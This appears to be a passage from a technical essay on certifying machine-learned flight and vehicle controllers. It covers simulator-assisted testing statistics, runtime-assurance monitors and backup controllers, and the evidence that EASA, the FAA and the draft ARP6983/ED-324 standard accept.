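The precision depends on how often the paired results agree. If they disagree in 16 of the 100 pairs, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the 100 real trials alone. The tester would need about 124 real trials to get the same precision without the simulator, so the simulator saves about a fifth of the real trials. Giving the simulated results a weight of 0.63 instead of 1 increases the saving to about 30 per cent. If the simulator's successes and failures were unrelated to the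 robot's, using them at full weight would give a less precise estimate than ignoring them, even if the simulator's overall success rate were exactly right. The correlation across controllers discussed earlier doesn't measure this trial-by-trial agreement.

This method suits robots that fail often enough for a hundred trials to show how the simulator goes wrong, but it helps much less with rare failures. If none of 100 pairs has a real failure and a simulated success, such missed failures could still occur in nearly 3 per cent of missions. To show that the simulator misses fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 missions, the tester needs 2,995 matched real trials without a missed failure, as many as would be needed without a simulator. The tester has to check the pairs again after the controller is retrained, because the new controller may fail in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce.

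## Can monitoring in operation replace metrics established beforehand?

If a manufacturer can't prove that a learned controller is safe, or fly it long enough to count its failures, it can limit the harm the controller could do. In runtime assurance, a small monitor checks the vehicle in operation and hands control to a simple backup before the vehicle reaches a state the backup couldn't recover it from. The manufacturer then certifies the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the learned controller.

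Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that monitoring in operation is attractive because neither code-coverage tests nor formal proofs can yet rule out unintended behaviour in a learned component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller itself verifiable.

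### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is called Simplex. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a set of slides from a US Air Force programme, traces it to work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. It works as follows:

1. Before the vehicle enters service, engineers compute the backup's recoverable region, which contains the states from which the backup can regain control without the vehicle becoming unsafe.
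2. In each control cycle, the learned controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state that would result.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the command goes to the actuators.
4. If it is outside, the backup takes over while the vehicle is still recoverable.
5. When the vehicle is well inside the region again, the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

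If the vehicle starts inside the region, no permitted command can take it out, so the safety argument doesn't depend on what the controller has learned. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues give the Boeing 777 as a related example. A secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the 777's complex main controller within the 747's envelope.

### How delay shrinks the usable region

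The argument depends on the backup taking over in time. Take the unstable plant ẋ = x + u again, with commands limited to between −1 and 1. The backup commands u = −2x up to that limit, and can recover from any state with |x| below 1. The monitor has to allow for the worst case, in which the learned controller is pushing the state outwards with a full command. If the backup takes effect τ seconds after the state crosses a threshold s, the state has by then reached (s + 1)e^τ − 1. Keeping this below 1 requires

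s < 2e^(−τ) − 1

| Total delay τ | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 s | 0.81 |
| 0.2 s | 0.64 |
| 0.5 s | 0.21 |
| 0.69 s | 0 |

If the backup takes 0.69 seconds to act, no threshold is safe, because a fault that begins at the target can make the plant unrecoverable in that time. The delay includes the time to measure the state, run the check, operate the switch and reverse the actuators.

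Precautions against false alarms also take time. Suppose the monitor takes 20 readings a second and switches only after three in a row exceed the threshold. Waiting for the two extra readings adds 0.1 seconds, so a threshold of 0.64 has to drop to 0.48. If the readings can also be wrong by 0.1, the threshold has to drop to 0.38.

Aircraft can use up their margin quickly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 that fell more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds after its pilot lost consciousness. At that rate, an aircraft loses about 450 feet for each half-second of delay.

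ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which covers uncrewed aircraft, makes this distinction in its definitions. The "predefined bounds" are limits the aircraft must never exceed, and the monitor's "trigger threshold" is derived from them. In the example with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the bound is 1 and the threshold is 0.64. The standard also requires an input manager to check sensor data for consistency. The input manager, monitor, switch and backup must all meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

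### Measuring the monitor

A certifier needs five numbers for such a system:

- The missed-switch rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the backup doesn't take over in time.
- The false-switch rate is how often the backup takes over when the learned controller would have remained safe.
- The size of the recoverable region matters in comparison with the states that the mission requires.
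- The detection delay is the longest time between the vehicle crossing the threshold and the monitor's signal to switch.
- The share of the mission flown on the backup shows how much of the learned controller's performance the vehicle actually gets.

A low false-switch rate per check can still mean a high chance of a false switch over a flight. If a monitor checks 20 times a second and each check has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour is 51 per cent. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore bounds the chance of a false alarm over all the sampling times together. The share of time on the backup can also understate the effect of false switches. A three-second false switch is less than 0.1 per cent of an hour's flight, but it could force an aircraft to abandon a landing.

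Missed switches are harder to measure because dangerous situations are rare. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the probability of a missed failure by a sum of the form

δ + 1/(n + 1) + shift

Here δ is a chosen tolerance, n is the number of calibration examples, and the last term measures how far conditions in operation differ from those in calibration. Reducing the middle term to one in a million takes almost a million examples. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gets its calibration examples from simulated flights, which are cheap, but the last term then also includes any difference between the simulator and the aircraft.

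Runtime assurance can still reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the learned controller needs rescuing at most once in 1,000 missions, and the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of the rescues needed. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the vehicle is lost at most once in a million missions. Demonstrating each rate separately takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with 3 million missions to demonstrate the combined rate directly. The monitor has to be tested in dangerous situations, which engineers can create deliberately.

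Monitoring in operation is weakest when the same fault can affect both the controller and the monitor. If a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 missions, and 1 per cent of those errors come from a sensor fault that also stops the monitor from detecting them, that fault alone causes a loss once in 100,000 missions. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this problem in mobile-phone networks, where an attacker can corrupt some of the measurements. With noise-free measurements, a monitor can withstand q corrupted channels only if removing any 2q channels leaves enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity. Withstanding one faulty altimeter, for instance, requires at least three altimeters, because if there are only two and they disagree, the monitor can't identify the faulty one.

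### Making the main controller supply evidence

Simplex provides a backup for the controller but not for perception. Chow and colleagues argue that a car's monitor should be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound (it prevents accidents across a wide range of conditions), and that an ordinary monitor can't be all three. A monitor could be sound by never letting the car move, or honest by never intervening, but being both sound and honest while still being useful requires perception too complex to verify.

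Their alternative, certified control, makes the main controller prove that each action is safe. To continue straight ahead, for example, the controller submits a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of laser-scanner points. The scanner signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can't invent points. The monitor checks that the points span the lane, lie beyond the stopping distance and leave no gap wide enough to hide an obstacle of a specified size. The controller can use any algorithm to filter out reflections off snow. If the algorithm also removes the points from a real obstacle, the certificate will contain a gap and the monitor will reject it.

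Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to represent snow and plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when only confetti was in the way and rejected it when the controller had wrongly filtered out the cables. The monitor has 82 lines of code, while the controller's part has 2,231. One setting guarantees only that no obstacle wider than 90 centimetres lies 96 metres ahead, which rules out a car but not a motorcycle.

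The method works less well for lane markings. In recorded drives, the monitor caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driving system, but it also rejected correct markings that were faded or hidden by traffic. Certified control therefore makes missed switches less likely, but it causes more false ones when good evidence isn't available. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels 5.6 metres.

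### Tests on vehicles

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. In 4,000 idealised simulations with injected faults, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was always enough. On the real robot it wasn't. These are the totals for three backup arrangements on three circular paths:

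| Look-ahead | Backup takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for its equations, but the equations omitted effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay. Jäger and colleagues found a sufficient look-ahead by trial, so the result on the real robot comes from testing and is not a proof. Seventy takeovers with no violations rule out only a failure rate above about 4 per cent.

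The system then supervised a neural network that imitated a human driver. Over three runs with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track. The check took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. It blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

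command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of its recoverable region, and β sets how sharply the backup's influence grows. At the edge, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees.

The paper reports success at all 14 test points, in which pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and load. But the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response was more complex than the model's. The aircraft also bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, and the system began intervening earlier than necessary. The flights are good evidence that such a system can work on a full-size jet. But they didn't involve a learned controller, which might fail in ways that a test pilot wouldn't think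 to imitate.

A learned controller can still fail often when a safety shield protects it. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts at one mission without a shield. With the shield, it succeeded in 20 of 36 and failed the other 16.

### Rushby's objection

Damage to the aircraft creates a much larger model error than wheel slip. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, Rushby compares the Simplex monitor to a guardrail. When the aircraft reaches it, the certified backup takes over. But engineers designed the backup for an undamaged aircraft, so the guardrail has to be removed after damage, when the aircraft most needs the adaptive controller. Rushby thinks that nobody could certify an automatic system for deciding when to remove it, and that pilots would never use a manual one.

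Suppose, in the example, that the guardrail stays in place after damage leaves the actuator with 40 per cent of its effect. An adaptive controller that has learned this can recover from any state below 0.4. The backup's command of −2x now produces a correction of only 0.8x, which is too weak to counter the plant's outward motion at a rate of x. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the monitor switches to the backup at 0.21. If a gust pushes the state to 0.3, the monitor therefore switches to the backup, which loses control of the plant, although the adaptive controller would have recovered.

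Rushby also doubts that engineers could certify the system for a specified list of damage, since a broken part might stay attached and flap. He sees a better use for Simplex on healthy aircraft, where an adaptive controller could improve efficiency and replace many of the scheduled gains, of which there can be as many as 30 sets. The backup would have to be safe but wouldn't have to perform well, so it would need fewer sets. Supporters of adaptive control often cite the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics and crashed at Sioux City, but Rushby replies that a better aircraft would be preferable.

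### Keeping adaptation small, or measuring the damage

One reply, which Rushby himself discusses, is an assume-guarantee argument. The fixed part of the controller guarantees stability if the learned correction is small, and the learning rule guarantees a small correction if the fixed part keeps the error small. On the undamaged plant, let the fixed part command −2x, and add a learned correction v and a disturbance d of at most 0.1:

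ẋ = −x + v + d

If v never exceeds 0.15, a state that starts within 0.25 stays there. If the learning rule also keeps v to at most 0.6 times the largest error so far, v cannot exceed 0.15 while the error stays within 0.25. Neither limit can be broken before the other, so both hold. The argument would fail if the rule could make v as large as the error, because an error of 0.25 would then allow v to exceed 0.15.

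A monitor can enforce the limit by cutting off any larger correction, which makes the argument independent of the learning rule. But damage may require a correction larger than the limit allows. With the actuator at 40 per cent and a steady push of 0.1, the system drifts away under the limited controller even when it starts at the target, while an unlimited controller could recover from any state below 0.3. Rushby suggests removing the limit for a "Hail Mary", a last attempt when the aircraft would otherwise be lost. That may save some aircraft, but it offers a certifier no guarantee, and it brings back the question of when to switch.

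Another reply is to update the guardrail. Jäger and colleagues store a recoverable region for each range of path curvature, and the monitor uses only those that apply to the path ahead. Engineers could do the same for actuator effectiveness. If an estimator put effectiveness between 40 and 60 per cent, and the backup raised its gain to match, the threshold for a delay of 0.2 seconds would be about 0.25. The certifier would then have to approve the estimator too. The method also covers only conditions included beforehand, so Rushby's point about listing the damage still applies. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. This allows more complex backups, but a check that predicts the aircraft's motion still needs a model of the damaged aircraft.

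Other monitors estimate how well the learning is going. Jacklin describes a NASA tool, tested on an F-15, that estimates confidence in a neural network from the variance of its weights, without needing to know their correct values. After a two-degree fault in the left tail surface, the tool reported high confidence while the control errors were small, but this is only one case, and steady weights can still be wrong. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) uses simulations to relate a network's internal activity to its performance, so that a watchdog can flag conditions outside the validated range. A system that adjusts the adaptation gain to hold a chosen phase margin also acts on its estimate. A warning alone helps only if the aircraft has a backup that still works.

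### Which metrics move to the monitor

A certifier no longer needs stability margins, a Lyapunov proof or a region of attraction for the learned controller wherever both the monitor and the backup work, an area ASTM calls the system's coverage. The manufacturer can also retrain the controller without repeating the whole safety demonstration, and the ASTM standard explicitly allows such updates with minimal changes to the approval.

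The backup controller, rather than the learned one, needs those metrics. If the backup is a fixed linear controller, the usual 6 dB gain margin and 45 degree phase margin apply to it, and its recoverable region replaces the learned controller's region of attraction. Limits on perception error apply to the monitor's sensors. The backup still needs its own delay margin, and the monitor needs a separate limit on reaction time, based on how far the worst command could push the vehicle before the backup takes effect.

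Monitoring doesn't replace measures of control authority, since no backup can use forces the actuators can't produce. It also doesn't replace tests of how well the learned controller does its task. Each retrained version needs new measurements of mission success, false switches and time on the backup, because a version that strays towards the threshold more often may be just as safe but finish fewer missions. If the aircraft is damaged in a way the system doesn't cover, the certifier again needs evidence about the adaptive controller itself.

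## What evidence do certification authorities accept?

A manufacturer needs approval from an authority such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to put a learned controller in an aircraft. Both now have policies on machine learning. They have started with networks that stop learning before they enter service and with functions whose failure would do limited harm, which excludes most flight control.

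### Where the existing standards fall short

Approval of a conventional aircraft system depends on several linked standards. ARP4761 covers the safety assessment, and ARP4754 covers development of the whole system. DO-178C covers its software, and DO-254 covers its electronic hardware. The safety assessment gives each item a development assurance level from A (the highest) to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. A higher level requires more evidence.

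Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why a trained network breaks this chain. The standards assume that engineers can write down what the software should do, trace each line of code to a requirement, and check the result with repeatable tests. As with the fuel gauge, nobody can trace a network's weights to its requirements. (The three authors work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from an agreed route to approval.)

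Structural coverage, a common software measurement, also becomes almost meaningless for neural networks. It is the share of the code that the tests have executed, and a low figure normally means that some functions are untested. But every input to a network passes through all its neurons, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. For example, the earlier controller u = −2 tanh(x) is one line of code. A test at x = 1 executes all of it and finds nothing wrong, though the plant diverges when it starts at x = 2.

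### How far approvals reach

The assurance levels determine what a manufacturer can currently propose. The table adds the failure rates that certifiers of large aircraft usually allow for each kind of effect, and the failure-free hours that would demonstrate them with 95 per cent confidence:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Open to trained networks? |
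|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Not yet |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Not yet |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes, in EASA's early policy |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes, and the FAA has accepted a method for one |

A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours annually, enough to check a Level C function directly but not a Level A one. This is a good reason to start with the least critical functions, though operating experience with them provides little evidence about whether a network could meet the Level A limit.

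If an aircraft can't fly without its control system, that system is normally assigned Level A. A runtime monitor with a certified backup might allow the safety assessment to put the learned controller at a lower level, because its errors would no longer be catastrophic. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA doesn't let an applicant assume a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that the monitor and backup contain the errors.

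EASA also classifies systems by how much they leave to people, using a separate scale with confusingly similar names. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as assisting a person, Level 2 systems as acting automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems as operating with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned controller that moves the control surfaces while a pilot supervises would be at least Level 2. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. This is especially true of a control loop, where an oscillation can become dangerous within seconds.

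### Two routes to approval

EASA wrote general guidance first and will base its rules on it. It published the second issue of its AI concept paper, covering Levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. On 3 June 2026 it released a proposed third issue, which it says adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), and symbolic AI. The consultation closed on 12 August.

EASA published the first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation.

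Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications through special conditions based on the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's account of its work for the September conference lists guidance, research and the rule proposal, but no approved system.

The FAA works from individual projects towards general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance as a set of principles, without detailed certification rules. Applicants use existing methods where those work, and agree on anything new with the FAA in an issue paper, which settles how a particular project will comply. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals are for learned AI.

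Collins Aerospace took an early network through this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it, so it is a Level D function. Collins gave the FAA three kinds of evidence:

- a description of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to work
- a record of the training data and the training process
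- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA accepted the method in an approved issue paper. This is progress, but the example is a very favourable one. The network, which recommends altitudes to pilots, replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing, so engineers could use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test input. They have no such reference for a controller that flies a damaged aircraft. That controller's outputs also change its next inputs, whereas the network's recommendations affect its later inputs only if the pilot follows them.

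### The joint standard

Manufacturers would prefer one standard that both authorities accept, as they have for software with DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard will have two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, describes the standard as covering crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems.

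The draft adds a layer between the system standard and the software standard. The new unit is the machine-learning constituent, which contains one or more trained models and the data processing they need. Its development goes roughly as follows:

1. The safety assessment assigns an assurance level. If the level is above C, the developer cannot use the standard.
2. Engineers write requirements for the constituent's performance and for the quality of its data.
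3. They collect data and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
4. They train the model and verify it against the requirements.
5. They turn the trained model into software or hardware under DO-178C or DO-254.
6. They check in the complete system that the installed model still performs like the trained one.

The last step matters more for a controller than for an adviser. The bank-angle autopilot with a gain of 12 tolerates only 0.03 seconds of extra delay. If a network replaced it and took 0.04 seconds longer to run on the flight computer than the designers had assumed, the loop would be unstable even if every output matched the trained model's. Engineers therefore have to compare timing as well as outputs.

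The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, and only models that don't adapt. SAE International and EUROCAE say they excluded online learning to limit risk. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require should follow by the end of June 2027.

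The two bodies don't describe trained models consistently. EUROCAE's page calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic", while the joint presentation treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect. The presentation is more accurate for a frozen network, which normally gives the same output for the same input. But engineers don't know in advance how well the network will handle inputs they haven't tried.

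### What applicants have to measure

In its concept papers, EASA asks applicants to choose performance metrics for the model and test it on independent data that represent its operating conditions. Applicants must also assess the completeness and accuracy of the data, the model's response to noise and small changes in its inputs, and its ability to generalise. Objective LM-04 requires them to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds.

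A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model could do on new inputs than on the ones engineers have measured. The simplest kind uses test data that played no part in training. With m independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √[ln(1/δ)/(2m)]

If a network gets 1 per cent of 10,000 test inputs wrong, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate is at most 2.2 per cent, which is the measured 1 per cent plus a margin of 1.2 percentage points.

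Another kind of bound uses the training data and the complexity of the network. If the network has N weights of b bits each, training chooses one of 2^(Nb) possible networks, and a simple bound that holds for all of them at once is

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(Nb ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)]

For 1,000 weights of 32 bits and 10,000 training examples, the added term is 1.05. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 111 million examples. More refined theories give tighter bounds, but a certifier should ask which theory an applicant has used and whether the resulting bound is below 1. EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods for generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

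Both formulas assume that the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data. A controller breaks this assumption because its commands help determine which states the aircraft reaches. Both formulas also limit only the average error, so they don't rule out rare errors occurring together, which can destabilise the control loop.

The FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model in meetings with industry, and expects applicants to turn them into requirements for their own system. They can be tried on the one-neuron controller. Suppose that a network has learned the law u = −2 tanh(x) perfectly from examples covering every state from −3 to 3:

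| Characteristic | What it describes | Result for the one-neuron controller |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Exact |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Smooth, and always between −2 and 2 |
| Expected error | Statistical error of the model's predictions | Zero |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, statistically | As high as the number of tests allows |
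| Sensitivity | Change in output for a small change in input | At most 2 |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs | Complete |

Despite these excellent results, the plant diverges from any start beyond 1.915, which is well inside the range the data covered. The six characteristics describe the network as a function and leave out the loop it forms with the plant, including the loop's delay margin, region of attraction and control authority. The aircraft must still satisfy the ordinary rules on stability and control, so a good flight-test programme might find the problem, but an applicant who relied on the six figures alone to justify a controller would miss it.

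Low sensitivity is good in a network that processes camera images, because noise should not change its output, but it can make a controller fail. For a controller of the form u = −k tanh(x), the sensitivity near zero is k, and this plant is stable near zero only if k is greater than 1. A controller with k = 0.5 is less sensitive than one with k = 2, but it can't stabilise the plant. A requirement for a controller's sensitivity therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and both have to come from an analysis of the closed loop.

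Neither authority's list includes a pass mark that applies to every system. SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but the thresholds have to come from each system's requirements. Applicants propose the thresholds, and the authority decides whether they are strict enough.

### Controllers that go on learning

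The evidence an authority will accept depends mainly on when learning stops:

| Kind of system | Position in civil aviation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gain schedule | Existing methods apply, because every gain is known before takeoff |
| Expert system with fixed rules | Already in use to assist and advise |
| Network trained with supervision, then frozen | Case-by-case approval, with a joint standard in draft for levels up to C |
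| Network trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | In EASA's proposed guidance, but outside the first issue of the joint standard |
| Controller that adapts in flight | Outside the joint standard and both authorities' first approvals |

Extending the guidance to reinforcement learning doesn't by itself allow adaptive control, because a developer can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze its weights before the first flight. The certifier then has one fixed set of weights to examine.

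A classical adaptive controller fits the machine-learning standard especially badly, because engineers write its learning rule by hand. Its code never changes, so a developer could argue that DO-178C already covers it and that the machine-learning standard is irrelevant. Wilkinson and colleagues examined this possibility for the FAA and concluded that it is hard to say whether DO-178C suits adaptive systems in general, because these systems differ so much, but that engineers can decide for a particular design. They went through the DO-178C objectives one by one for an example controller and identified additional system-level objectives that might be necessary.

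The certification record fits these policies. Nguyen reported in 2018 that no authority had certified an adaptive flight controller for commercial airspace, and nothing in the policies suggests that any has since. The policies don't forbid an application, since the FAA can consider a new method case by case, but the first applicant would have to develop and defend most of the method alone.

### Other authorities, other evidence

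Armed services approve their own aircraft and can accept risks that a civil authority would not. Under the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a designated official formally accepts the remaining risk. Greater risks require a more senior official. This lets a service use an adaptive controller in a guided bomb, which carries nobody and flies once, without first showing that the same controller would suit an airliner. The evidence from such a programme is useful to a civil certifier only if it includes the failures and the flight conditions, because the certifier can't rely on the service's decision to accept the risk.

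Developers of automated road vehicles rely more on a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim such as "the car is safe enough for these roads" to the evidence for it. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around such a case and sets no pass mark for the vehicle's performance. The University of York's guidance *Sufficiency of the learning process* takes a similar approach to the learning itself. Its objective is a learning approach appropriate to the safety requirements, and meeting it includes choosing between offline and online learning. A developer could therefore argue for a system that learns in service, whereas the joint aviation standard rules out such systems.

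### Thresholds or arguments

Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the standards committee's draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model that flies. Jacklin made much the same complaint about DO-178B.

The FAA has a good point, because two networks trained with the same data and procedure but different random starting weights may behave differently in a rare situation. Their process records will be nearly identical, so only measurements of the finished networks can reveal the difference.

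But the reliability of measurements also depends on the process behind them. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 per cent of new inputs, and half of the test set consists of copies of training examples, which it gets right. Its measured error will be 2.5 per cent, and an auditor could discover the copying only by tracing where the data came from. A certifier needs the process records to know whether to believe the measurements, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

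A harder disagreement is whether to judge the measurements against numerical thresholds or use them as evidence in a safety argument. Thresholds let a certifier treat every applicant alike and refuse any who fail to meet them. They work for gain and phase margins, which have a service record going back decades. No such record exists for data completeness or the size of a certified region, so a threshold set today would be a guess, and manufacturers would soon design to it. In a safety argument, an applicant can use whatever measure suits the system, but the argument's quality depends on the people who write and review it. An applicant can leave out an awkward case, and two reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same argument.

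*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), names safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps in the field, along with a shortage of people with the right training. It divides the assurance gap into machine-learning components and verification more generally, and calls for more research on both. It also notes that machine learning is not the only path to autonomy, and that designers should weigh its benefits against the difficulty of verifying it.

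One gap in the white paper affects both sides of the dispute. Different layers of an autonomous vehicle represent the world in different forms, and researchers don't consistently state which form and assumptions they use. The software that switches between modes may use logical statements, while the control loop uses differential equations. For example, a safety argument might include the claim that the backup takes over "if the actuator has failed". The control engineer needs to know whether an actuator with 40 per cent of its effect left counts as failed, because the backup may already be unable to recover the aircraft at that point. A threshold on the actuator's effectiveness would make the claim precise, and the safety argument would show why the threshold matters.

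Under the old US Air Force specification for flight control systems, a contractor could argue for margins below the default, down to a fixed minimum. For a learned controller, an authority could similarly set a default delay margin in seconds, allow an applicant to argue for a smaller one based on the aircraft's actual computers and actuators, and set a fixed minimum. The authority would need flight results from good and bad controllers to choose the default, and so far most of those results come from a few research aircraft.
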